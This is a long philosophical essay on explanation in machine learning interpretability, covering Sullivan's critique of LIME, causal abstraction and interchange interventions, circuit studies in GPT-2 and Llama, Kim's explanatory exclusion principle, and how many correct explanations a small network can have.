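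Sullivan's framework for "separating idealization from deceptive 'explanations'" begins with the purpose of an explanation. The next steps are to identify the kind of idealisation involved, the ideals that govern it, and rules for testing whether a method meets them. The last step is to examine how users receive the explanation. Sullivan applies the framework to LIME.

LIME's designers wanted people to trust a model when it deserves trust. Sullivan points out that trust can rest on different things. A patient may trust a doctor without understanding the diagnosis, but a rejected loan applicant may want to know the reason for the decision. To serve the applicant, LIME has to identify what the decision depended on.

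The kind of idealisation that seems to suit this purpose is *minimalist idealisation*, which Sullivan takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens. A minimalist explanation includes as few factors as possible, keeps the ones that made a difference and distorts only those that didn't. Its ideals are therefore simplicity and the isolation of difference-makers. Sullivan considers three rules that could turn these ideals into a test:

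- *Map*: the surrogate gives the same output as the black box for every input.
- *Elimination*: if we remove any combination of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the black box makes the same decision.
- *Prob*: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

LIME fails the map rule. In a 2019 comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method matched the black box's decisions about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Even if LIME met the rule, that would not be enough for the applicant, because a surrogate could match every decision and still give the wrong reasons. A probabilistic rule, which gives the most probable reason, may be good enough for an engineer looking for bugs, but the applicant wants the actual reason.

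The elimination rule comes closer to what the applicant needs, and it is important that it covers combinations of features. Suppose a model rejects anyone with high debt or a low income, and this applicant has both. Correcting only one would not change the decision, so a method that considers only single changes could mark both as irrelevant. Correcting both would reverse the decision, so an explanation that treated both as irrelevant would fail the test. The rule also needs Strevens's demand for as few factors as possible, because an explanation that listed every feature would leave nothing to remove and would pass automatically.

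Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the elimination rule to LIME, but there was indirect evidence against LIME. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues constructed cases in which explanations from LIME and SHAP hid the feature that mattered most to the classification.

Even a method that passed these tests could mislead the people who receive its explanations. Physicists know roughly where the gas law stops working, but a loan applicant is unlikely to know that LIME has replaced the bank's model with a linear one. Sullivan wants explanations to make their purpose and limits clear. If they do, she would even allow an explanation that leaves out the main reason for a decision. For example, advice on how to get a loan next time can't include changing one's race, even if race was the main reason for the rejection. The advice may still be useful, provided nobody presents it as the reason for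 the rejection.

Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and methods that recommend changes to an input often fail as minimalist idealisations. She suggests using several of them together, as chemists use two incompatible theories of chemical bonds. Slack's attacks on LIME didn't work against SHAP, although attacks on SHAP also affected LIME. But using several methods requires a rule for weighing them when they disagree, and conflicting explanations may just confuse a user.

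### Retreat or refinement

Woodward and Strevens allow an idealised explanation to be correct even if parts of it are false, provided that the dependence it describes is real. This is not a retreat from realism, as it would be if any useful falsehood could be correct. Kim's realism leaves room for this view, because he allowed one explanation to depict R more accurately than another.

The bats are a harder case, because population size and sexual reproduction do affect how traits spread. A realist can still accept the model if returning favours helps real bats in roughly the way it helps the imaginary ones. An explanation can therefore misdescribe real causes, as long as the dependence it cites approximately holds. The Dutch nitrogen model did not meet this condition, because its 5-kilometre limit changed how much pollution appeared to come from roads, which was what people wanted to know.

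Somebody has to check that the dependence remains. Physicists can do this for the gas law by adding terms for the forces between molecules. Sullivan notes that each added term makes a vanishingly small difference under the conditions where the law works. Fleisher compares surrogates to models of bat evolution or climate change, which we have to judge by their predictions and other theoretical virtues because we have no independent access to what they describe. But a network is much easier to experiment on than a climate, because anyone with a copy can change an input or a hidden value and run it again.

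An explanation that seems convincing still needs such a check. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites, among the critics' evidence, a study in which explanation methods gave intuitively reassuring results even for untrained models.

The check also has to match what the explanation is used for. Some scientists explain a model in order to learn about the world. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model doesn't show how the world produces the outcomes that the model predicts. It can at most suggest hypotheses, which scientists must support with other evidence. If a network predicted storms from barometer readings alone, a faithful explanation of its forecasts would cite those readings, which don't cause storms.

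## How an interpretation is tested against the computation

An explanation's *behavioural faithfulness* is how well it matches the network's outputs. Anyone who can run the network can test this by trying more inputs. Its *faithfulness to the computation* is how well it matches the network's intermediate steps, and testing this requires access to the hidden values.

Circuit researchers often use "faithful" in a sense between these two. They keep the activations inside a proposed circuit, replace the others with activations from a different input, and check whether the model still gives the same answer. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used such a score to find circuits in four language models, selecting the smallest circuit that scored at least 85%. *Query Circuits* (2025) also ran the reverse test, which removes the circuit and keeps everything else. If the model depends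 on the circuit, its answers should get much worse.

In these tests, researchers intervene inside a model but judge the results by its outputs. The tests can therefore show which components a behaviour depends on without showing what those components compute. A circuit of *h1* and *h2* would pass both tests whether we interpreted *h2* as detecting two 1s or a difference between the inputs.

### The explanation inside the network

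Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect more than this from *mechanistic interpretability*, the part of the field that tries to describe a network's internal algorithm. They require a mechanistic explanation to be:

- *Model-level*. It concerns the neural network itself, not the larger system around it, such as the tools that a chatbot can use.
- *Ontic*. It cites real entities. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether.
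- *Causal-mechanistic*. It goes step by step from cause to effect. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" fails because it cites only a law. An explanation that describes how the atoms vibrate more and move apart passes.
- *Falsifiable*. It makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes similar work in terms that philosophers use to study mechanisms. Researchers break a network into parts, locate a function in each part, and put the parts back together to explain the whole. Others besides Ayonrinde and Jaburi also demand falsifiable claims, and Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for them.

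These conditions are stricter than Kim's realism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that "the cube is heavy because it is made up of tungsten atoms" cites real entities but describes no causal steps, so it is not a mechanistic explanation. Kim could still count it as correct, because by 1994 he allowed for the dependence of a whole on its parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are only marking off one kind of research, and don't regard other kinds of explanation as worthless.

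They also hold that a network that *generalises*, meaning that it does well on inputs outside its training data, already contains an explanation of its own behaviour. They call this the *ur-explanation*, the idealised explanation of what the network does on some range of inputs in terms of the structures it learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

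Their definition of *explanatory faithfulness* compares the network's activations at each layer *i*, written *xᵢ*, with the activations *sᵢ* that an explanation E implies for that layer. E is faithful over a set of data to the extent that *sᵢ* closely matches *xᵢ* at every layer for the inputs in that set.

Read literally, this definition allows some false explanations. Suppose someone thinks the two-input network adds its inputs at *h1*, checks whether the total at *h1* exceeds 1, and stores the answer at *h2*. This explanation gives the right values of *h1*, *h2* and *y* for all four inputs. But *h2* does not depend on *h1*, because both units receive the inputs directly. If a researcher sets *h1* to 2 while both inputs are 0, *h2* stays at 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi elsewhere require an explanation's causal structure to be faithful to the network's at each stage, which would exclude this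 case. But comparing activations on ordinary inputs would not be enough to reveal the mistake.

Their account of *representations*, patterns of activation that stand for something, does involve interventions. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they set three conditions. The pattern must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and a researcher must be able to produce a *mis*representation by copying in the pattern from another input. In the two-input network, *h2* meets all three conditions for the property "both inputs are 1". It is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1. If we set it to 0 when the inputs are 1 and 1, the output rises from 0 to 2. If we copy its original value from that run into a run on 1 and 0, the output falls from 1 to −1.

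### The no-miracles argument

Researchers can't look up an ur-explanation and compare their own explanation with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore borrow the *no-miracles argument*, which philosophers use to defend scientific realism, the view that our best scientific theories are approximately true and that the things they posit exist. Scientific theories accurately predict things that nobody had observed when scientists proposed the theories. Satellite navigation, for example, relies on relativity's predictions. This success would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, so we should think they are roughly true.

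Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply the argument to networks, which make accurate predictions about new data in tasks such as recognising images and playing Go. They argue that this would be miraculous if a network's representations and computations didn't correspond at least roughly to structure in its training data, and so in the world. They conclude that such networks contain ur-explanations. They then apply the argument to the explanations that researchers propose. If an explanation E predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations are representations by Harding's standard, it would be a remarkable coincidence for E not to roughly match the ur-explanation.

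The argument about networks does not show that there is an ur-explanation of the kind researchers want. Every output has a trace, the full record of its computation, so in one sense there is something to find. But researchers want something shorter, and a network's accurate predictions reveal little about whether it exists. The network might succeed because it has learned one general algorithm, or because it combines thousands of rules of thumb that each work on some of the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some models memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". Good results on new data rule out pure memorisation, but not a large collection of rules.

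Even if there is an ur-explanation, people may not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider that networks may rely on "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. They call the opposite view the *principle of explanatory optimism*. In its weak form, the principle is that people can understand most of what is important to a network's behaviour. They present it as a conjecture that the field depends on, and leave the arguments for and against it to future work.

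The no-miracles argument does even less to show that an ur-explanation is unique. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list uniqueness among their conclusions, but no step of the argument supports it. If success is a sign of approximate truth, two successful explanations are both likely to be roughly true, and the argument doesn't rule out there being two. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), mentions two research groups that proposed mechanisms for the same model. Both explanations appeared valid, but they were inconsistent. The paper recommends comparing explanations by their "virtues", such as simplicity and success on data that were unavailable when the explanation was proposed. This may help researchers choose between explanations, but it doesn't show that only one is correct.

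The argument is more convincing for explanations that researchers propose, because researchers can check them against the network's internal values. An explanation that correctly predicts thousands of activations, and the effects of changing them, is unlikely to be completely wrong.

The chance that an explanation is right, given that it passes a test, depends on how many wrong explanations could also pass. Suppose that 1 in 100 candidate explanations is right, that a right one always passes, and that a wrong one passes 5% of the time. Out of 100 candidates, about five wrong explanations should pass along with the right one, so an explanation that passes has only about a 1 in 6 chance of being right. An earlier formal version of the no-miracles argument left out the base rate, which is the share of candidates that are right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer readers to a 2016 version by Richard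 Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that includes it. The base rate for explanations of networks is hard to estimate, though, since researchers can usually think of many candidates and try them in many places.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also admit that the statistical tests researchers run may provide "much too weak evidence" of faithfulness. They cite a 2023 account of how a network does modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, as one explanation that they think matches the network layer by layer. Other explanations match less closely, and a model's performance changes noticeably when researchers substitute them for part of its computation.

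### What the interpreter contributes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation of a network depends on the interpreter's theory and values. The interpreter's values determine how much precision is enough. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer a model roughly in the right direction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who wrote that we can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that we also have to choose how to measure precision.

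Even methods that look automatic depend on theoretical assumptions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features without human labels. Anyone who uses one assumes that the activations are sums of features and that only a few features are active at a time. If a model stores a concept in another form, the method may miss it.

A realist can accept most of this, since whether E "closely matches" the network is a fact about the network once someone has chosen a scale and a metric. But accepting it makes it harder to defend the claim that there is only one ur-explanation. At best, there could be one for each choice of precision and metric, and the no-miracles argument doesn't establish that either.

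### Swapping values between two runs

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give a more exact account of when an algorithm describes a network. They treat both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Behavioural faithfulness is the simplest case, in which the algorithm has an input and an output but no intermediate variables.

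An *alignment* determines which interventions on the algorithm match which interventions on the network. It assigns each variable in the algorithm to a group of units in the network and translates the values of those units into values of the variable. We can build any alignment by ignoring some units, combining others into one variable, and treating several values as the same. Treating values as the same can even improve an explanation. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If we say it pecked because the target was crimson, we wrongly suggest it would not have pecked at a scarlet one.

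To test an alignment, researchers use *interchange interventions*. They run the network on one input, the *source*, and record the values of some hidden units. Then they run it on another input, the *base*, but overwrite those units with the recorded values. They make the matching swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that, for neural networks, it may be more natural to consider only interventions that use values the model itself produces. A variable in the algorithm that can only be true or false, for instance, has no value that corresponds to setting *h2* to 500.

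Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the method on a puzzle with four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is true if the first two shapes match and the last two do too, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair, then compares the two results. If the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is false. The source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, whose first pair does not match. If we copy the result of the first comparison from the source into the base, neither pair counts as matching, so the answer should become true.

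Geiger and colleagues hand-built a network that carries out this algorithm, with four hidden units for each comparison. There are 81 possible inputs. Running their code shows that the network and the algorithm agree on every swap, including all 531,441 that take the two comparisons from separately chosen sources.

A network that learns a task in training is harder to align, because several units may together store one variable. For example, two units might store two inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, so that each unit holds a mixture of both. A researcher can undo the rotation, make the swap and rotate the values back, and some methods learn a suitable rotation automatically. But *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) warns that perfect causal abstraction is unlikely in networks that learn complex tasks from data,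 so researchers need a measure of partial success.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, use *interchange intervention accuracy*. This is the share of base–source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after matching swaps. For an algorithm A, a network N, a variable V and *n* possible inputs:

accuracy = (1/*n*²) · Σ [A(*b*, V ← *s*) = κ(N(*b*, V ← *s*))]

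The sum runs over every base *b* and source *s*. A(*b*, V ← *s*) is the algorithm's output for the base when V is set to the value it has for the source, and N(*b*, V ← *s*) is the network's output after the matching swap. The function κ translates the network's output into the algorithm's terms, for instance by turning a number into true or false. The square brackets equal 1 if the two sides are the same and 0 otherwise. Large models have too many pairs to test them all, so researchers usually test a random sample.

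The same paper describes a small network that gives the right output for every input but fails some swaps. It computes AND, which is true only if *a* and *b* are both 1. One hidden unit has the value 0.45*a* + 0.05*b* and the other has 0.05*a* + 0.5*b*. The network adds them, subtracts 1 and outputs true if the result is positive. The algorithm stores *a* in one variable and *b* in another, and checks whether both are 1. Suppose the base input is *a* = 0, *b* = 1, and we replace the first hidden unit's value with its value for *a* = 1, *b* = 0. After the matching swap, the algorithm has 1 in both variables and outputs true, but the network gets 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs false.

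Each of the two hidden units allows 16 swaps, and the network's output differs from the algorithm's in six of the 32, so the accuracy is 81.25%. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network to give the algorithm's output after a swap. A single training step changed the weights slightly and raised the accuracy to 100%, while all four ordinary outputs stayed the same. Two networks can therefore behave identically on every input even though an algorithm describes the computation in only one of them.

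### Swaps in the two-input network

A natural explanation of the two-input network is "OR but not AND". On this explanation, *h1* computes whether at least one input is 1, *h2* computes whether both are, and the output is 1 if *h1* is true and *h2* is false. If we replace the base's *h1* with the source's, the network outputs the source's *h1* minus twice the base's *h2*. Each cell of the table gives the network's output first and the algorithm's second.

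| Base | Source 0, 0 | Source 0, 1 or 1, 0 | Source 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 or 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| 1, 1 | −2 and 0 | −1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The network and the algorithm agree on 10 of the 16 swaps if we require the raw numbers to match, and on all 16 if we count any output above 0.5 as 1 and anything else as 0. The difference comes from the choice of κ. Swapping *h2* instead gives the same two scores. The threshold seems fair if people use the network only to get a yes or a no, but if another program uses the raw number, it matters that the output can be 2.

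"Count the ones and subtract twice AND" does better. On this explanation, *h1* holds the number of 1s among the inputs, and *h2* is 1 if both inputs are 1. It matches the raw output on all 16 swaps of either unit because it restates the network's own arithmetic. The false explanation, that the network computes *h2* from *h1*, matched every activation but agrees with the network on only 11 of the 16 swaps of *h1*, even with the threshold. For example, with a base of 0 and 0 and a source of 1 and 1, it implies that raising *h1* to 2 will also switch on *h2* and bring the output back to 0, but the network outputs 2.

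Some swaps do not test an explanation. Four of the 16 pairs use the same input as base and source, so they only check whether the ordinary outputs agree. Without a swap, inputs of 0 and 1 can only set (*h1*, *h2*) to (0, 0), (1, 0) or (2, 1). All ten raw matches for "OR but not AND" leave the hidden layer in one of these states, where we already knew that the outputs agreed. The six mismatches all come from combinations that no input produces, such as (2, 0).

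*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions researchers should evaluate. In this network, swaps that lead to an ordinary state can't show whether *h1* and *h2* make separate contributions to the output. To find out, a researcher has to change one without the usual change in the other, which produces an unusual combination. This is a reason to test states that the network never enters, though someone could object that what it does there doesn't matter.

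Another explanation, "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", also gives the right output for all four inputs. Its intermediate steps check whether *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, and whether *b* is 1 and *a* is 0. Each check gives opposite answers for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the network's hidden values are the same for both inputs, so nothing after the input layer could store the answers.

A swap confirms this. Suppose the base input is (0, 0) and we replace its answer to "*a* without *b*" with the answer from a source input. The algorithm then outputs 1 if the source is (1, 0) and 0 if it is (0, 1). The network gives the same output for both sources whichever hidden units we swap, so it must disagree with the algorithm for at least one of them. Geiger and colleagues note that, in general, an alignment fails if two inputs share a hidden state but have different values at the algorithm's corresponding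 step.

If we align "*a* without *b*" with the whole hidden layer anyway, the network and the algorithm agree on 11 of 16 swaps, with or without the threshold. That is more than the 10 of 16 for "OR but not AND" when raw outputs have to match. So a score of 60% or 70% doesn't show that an explanation is mostly right unless we also know what a wrong explanation would score on the same swaps.

### Two tests in language models

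*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests an algorithm in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The model read short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then answered a question about what one character believes a container holds. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes new activations for every token.

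Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model first retrieves a pointer to the drink's place in the story's order, first or second, and that later layers use this pointer to look up the drink itself. Under this proposal, the model does not carry the drink's name straight to the end of the prompt.

To test this, the researchers paired each story with a second one in which the characters and containers appear in the opposite order and the drinks are new. In one pair, the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. In the second story, the correct answer is tea, which comes first. The researchers copied the activations of the final token from the second story into a run on the original. If these activations contain the drink, the model should answer "tea". If they contain only the pointer to the first drink, the model should answer "beer", the first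 drink in the original.

The model consistently answered "beer" when the swap was at any layer from 34 to 52, and "tea" in all 80 cases when the swap was after layer 56. The lookup therefore seems to happen between layers 52 and 56. This is impressive evidence because "beer" is not the correct answer to either story, so the swap can't just have carried over a finished answer. Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model already answered correctly, and they measured the effect at every layer before deciding where the pointer was. But the algorithm predicted an answer that few other explanations would have.

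Another well-known explanation did less well in a recent test. It covers how GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". According to the explanation, the model is steered away from the repeated name by a group of *attention heads*, which are components that move information between tokens. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) swapped the variable that the published algorithm assigns to these heads. The model's answer flipped as predicted in 64.5% of pairs, compared with 3% for a random set of heads of the same size and zero for a deliberately false hypothesis.

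The low scores of these controls show that the explanation captures something real, but it still fails for about a third of the pairs. Other heads may be compensating, since earlier research found backup heads in GPT-2 that take over when researchers disable the main ones. Senthil Kumar trained a small addition to the model so that a smaller circuit could carry the behaviour, and the prediction then held in 93% of pairs, compared with 64.5% in the original model. As with the AND network, this shows that training can make a network fit an algorithm better.

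### Evidence of R, or R itself

A swap can show directly that one thing depends on another, for example when changing only *h2* changes *y*. This is about as close as anyone can get to observing Kim's relation R.

Geiger and colleagues go further in their 2021 paper, holding that having a particular causal structure consists in certain statements being true about what would happen under interventions. If so, agreement between an algorithm and a network on every possible swap guarantees that the network has the structure the algorithm describes. Researchers can run every swap in the two-input network, so for inputs of 0 and 1 this view would settle the matter in favour of "count the ones and subtract twice AND". Kim's account doesn't commit him to this view, since a realist can think that interventions reveal causes without thinking that causation consists in how things respond to interventions.

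Passing a test is only evidence that an interpretation of a language model is correct, whichever view of causation is right. Eighty cases are a small sample of the stories someone could write. Several variables may also fit the results of the same swaps. In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues told the model that one character could see what the other was doing, and found activations that affected its answers about what the observer believed. They could not determine exactly what those activations represent, because their stories had only two characters.

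Even if every possible swap succeeds, the swaps identify R only at a certain level of detail. With the 0.5 threshold, "OR but not AND" and "count the ones and subtract twice AND" both pass every swap. The two explanations are compatible, because at least one input is 1 exactly when the number of 1s is above zero. Both describe how the output depends on *h1*, one more precisely than the other, and a realist can accept both. Conflicting explanations that passed the same tests would be a more serious problem.

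A failed test can be more conclusive than a successful one. The two-input network does not contain the steps of "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", whichever hidden units one chooses. In a language model, though, failed swaps may mean that the researcher has the wrong algorithm, or has the right one but is looking in the wrong layer.

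## Whether one behaviour can have several correct explanations

Kim thought that realism limits how many explanations an event can have. His *principle of explanatory exclusion* is that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. Researchers who study neural networks often find several explanations of one behaviour that pass the same tests. If Kim was right, either some of these explanations are incomplete, or they depend on one another, or all but one are wrong.

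### From realism to exclusion

Moore explains how the principle follows from realism. A correct explanation of an event reports a relation, which Moore takes to be causation, between the event and its cause. If the explanation is complete, the cause is sufficient for the event. Kim also held that no event can have more than one sufficient cause at a given time. Two complete explanations of an event would therefore have to report the same cause.

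Suppose a physiological event is sufficient to make a person climb. The person would then have climbed whatever else happened. If their beliefs and desires are separate from the physiology, they are irrelevant to the climbing, and so is an explanation that cites them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes how Kim used the same reasoning about causes against philosophers who think that behaviour has both a sufficient physical cause and a separate mental one.

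An irrealist has little reason to accept the principle, since we can often derive one conclusion from two sets of premises. Even a realist needs an exception for *overdetermination*, in which an event has two causes that are each enough to produce it, and the philosopher Agustín Vicente states the principle so that it does not apply to these cases. If two rocks hit a window at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, each throw completely and independently explains why the window broke.

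Kim gave no general definition of "complete" or "independent". McIntyre (2002), in *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion*, notes that Kim relied on particular cases instead. In the main case, a psychological explanation of some behaviour is reducible to a physiological one. Kim said that "in truth there is only one explanation here", because both statements report the same relation R.

The philosopher Ausonio Marras objected that this counts too many statements as the same explanation. "The earthquake caused the building to collapse" and "the event that caused the building to collapse caused it to collapse" report the same R, but a listener learns why the building collapsed only from the first. Kim could answer that both are correct and only one is informative, but he would then need something besides R to distinguish them.

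### The threat to dependent explanations

Kim was at first also permissive about what counts as a cause. In 1984 he discussed a pain that is followed by fear. The pain depends on a brain state, which causes a second brain state, on which the fear depends. Kim thought this was enough to make the pain a cause of the fear. By 2005 he considered this an "empty verbal ploy", because the first brain state already does all the causing and calling the pain a cause as well doesn't change the facts.

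Kim did not revise his view of explanations to match, but Moore does. Moore's principle of *strong explanatory exclusion* allows only one complete explanation of any causal relation between events and makes even dependent explanations dispensable. For example, we usually explain sleep by tiredness. If an account of how the brain strengthens and remodels its connections is complete, we don't need the explanation by tiredness to describe the world fully.

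Moore accepts that a particular person may need the explanation by tiredness to understand why someone fell asleep. He claims only that we could do without it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who imagined a people called the Antipodeans who mastered neurology and chemistry before any other subject and explain all behaviour in terms of nerve cells. Moore thinks that they leave nothing undescribed, but he considers it a serious fault in a theory of mind if it makes psychological explanations dispensable. He directs this argument at the theory that mental events are just physical events under another description.

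### Weights and features

We can apply Moore's argument to a neural network. A trace, the full record of how the network computed an output, seems to explain that output completely. An account in terms of features, such as "the network detected praise", depends on the trace, so strong exclusion would make it dispensable. Ladyman's *Structural Realism and the Relationship between the Special Sciences and Physics* (2008) discusses a general version of the argument that threatens causes in every science except fundamental physics. If it succeeds, the physics of the chip makes the weights dispensable too.

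Someone who defines causes by interventions, as Woodward does, can resist the argument at an earlier step. Suppose a network has a praise feature, which is present when the activations of two units add up to more than 10, and the network labels a review positive when it is. For one review, the activations are 7 and 5. In his reasoning about the climber, Kim asks whether the effect would have occurred without the higher-level cause. But a researcher can't remove the feature while leaving the activations at 7 and 5. The label depends on the feature, because it changes if the researcher removes the feature by changing the activations to, say, 4 and 5, but stays positive if the researcher changes them to 6 and 6, which keeps the feature.

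*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines causal abstraction in a way that fits this reply. Under this definition, an intervention on the network matches an intervention on the algorithm if the two allow corresponding states. Setting the feature is then just setting some activations, so the feature and the activations are not competing causes of the label.

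Moore could answer that anyone who knew the network's equations could work out everything about the feature. That is true, but it shows only that we could do without the feature account, not that the account is incorrect. The trace of a single run also omits the fact that activations of 6 and 6 would have produced the same label. McIntyre adds that people can describe one dependence in many ways, and that if we insist on the lowest level we may lose sight of what we wanted to explain. For example, if we ask how a network recognises praise, a list of activations will not contain the word "praise".

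Critics of Kim have also argued that the two explanations explain different things. Here, the trace would explain a number and the feature account a verdict. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, find that none of the standard versions of this reply entirely succeeds. A realist doesn't need the reply here, because Kim's earlier position already allows both explanations to be correct, since they describe the same dependence in different detail.

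### Choosing a level of description

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that interpretations of a network cannot be unique. They define an interpretation as a causal model that abstracts one of the network's circuits. Building one requires choosing its variables, and different choices give different interpretations. At one extreme, the circuit counts as an interpretation of itself. At the other, a model with a single step from input to output also fits the network but omits the steps in between. Most useful interpretations lie between these extremes.

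Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an interpretation, which researchers can sometimes find out without knowing what the interpretation is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate equivalence, they make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour. They check whether one network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The equivalence score is close to 1 if they can't tell the two networks apart.

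One test of the method used networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks implemented six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. The average score was 0.43 between networks with different sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. Another test compared language models on completing "Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Scores averaged 0.73 within one of the GPT-2 and Pythia families, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

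Two networks can therefore behave alike and need different explanations. This is consistent with Kim's principle, which concerns a single event, because each network's output is a separate event. One network can also have several interpretations without conflict if one of them is a coarser version of another. For example, "OR but not AND" is a coarser version of "count the ones and subtract twice AND".

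Two explanations are rivals if they can't both be true, for instance because they predict different results for the same intervention. The claim that the two-input network computes *h2* from the inputs and the claim that it computes *h2* from *h1* are rivals.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, then interpreted it in two ways that correspond to common research strategies.

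In the *where-then-what* strategy, researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that still computed XOR. They then looked for ways to label every unit in each remaining circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations.

In the *what-then-where* strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of units that matched the algorithms' steps on every interchange intervention, which copies hidden values from one run into another. They found more than one answer to each of four questions.

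| Question | Answers found in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which circuit computes XOR? | 85 circuits |
| What do the units in a circuit compute? | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average |
| Which algorithm does the network carry out? | Both of the algorithms tested |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | 159 perfect alignments for the two algorithms together |

The first strategy produced 45,543 explanations and the second 159. Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search on networks with two to five units in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Of the networks for which they found any explanation, none had exactly one with the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did with the second.

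The textbook network would do better on the first strategy. It has only one circuit, because it no longer computes XOR if we remove any of its connections. The hidden unit *h1*, whose values are 0, 1 and 2, also has only one workable interpretation, which is OR. Drawing a line between 0 and 1 makes it OR, and drawing the line between 1 and 2 makes it AND. But *h2* is AND as well, so if we labelled *h1* as AND, the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) would get the same labels at both hidden units but produce different outputs, and no logic gate could connect the labels to the output.

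Suppose we give this network a second copy of each hidden unit, with the same weights, and count any output above 0.5 as 1. Seven different sets of hidden units can then each compute XOR on their own. Four contain one copy of *h1* and one of *h2*, two contain one copy of *h1* and both copies of *h2*, and one contains all four units. But the full explanation is still short: the network does the same calculation twice and adds the results.

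Many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted may be like this. They treat two explanations as incompatible if these place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network can contain an algorithm twice. When they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. We would expect this if the extra explanations came partly from spare units. Some of the explanations must still be rivals, though. If one person says that a unit's activation marks OR, and another says that the activation of the same unit in the same circuit marks AND, they disagree about what the activation stands for.

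A realist can answer that the tests were too weak to settle such disagreements. Méloux and colleagues accepted any labelling that fit the activations, which isn't enough to show that the rest of the network uses the distinction a label draws. The 159 alignments are better supported, because they passed every swap. Méloux and colleagues do not think preferring simple explanations would solve the problem, and they ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it includes one more unit.

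### Circuits that barely overlap

Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, but researchers can still look for alternatives. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete "Tom gave a book to" with "Anna" when everything else in the model is set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each got every sentence tested right.

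Chen and colleagues distinguish their two circuits from GPT-2's backup heads because they think both circuits are active when the model runs normally. They conclude that researchers should stop describing a circuit as *the* mechanism behind a behaviour.

Their own results make it doubtful that the two circuits work independently. When they removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. By contrast, if we remove one copy of each unit from the XOR network with duplicated units, the other copies still give the right answer.

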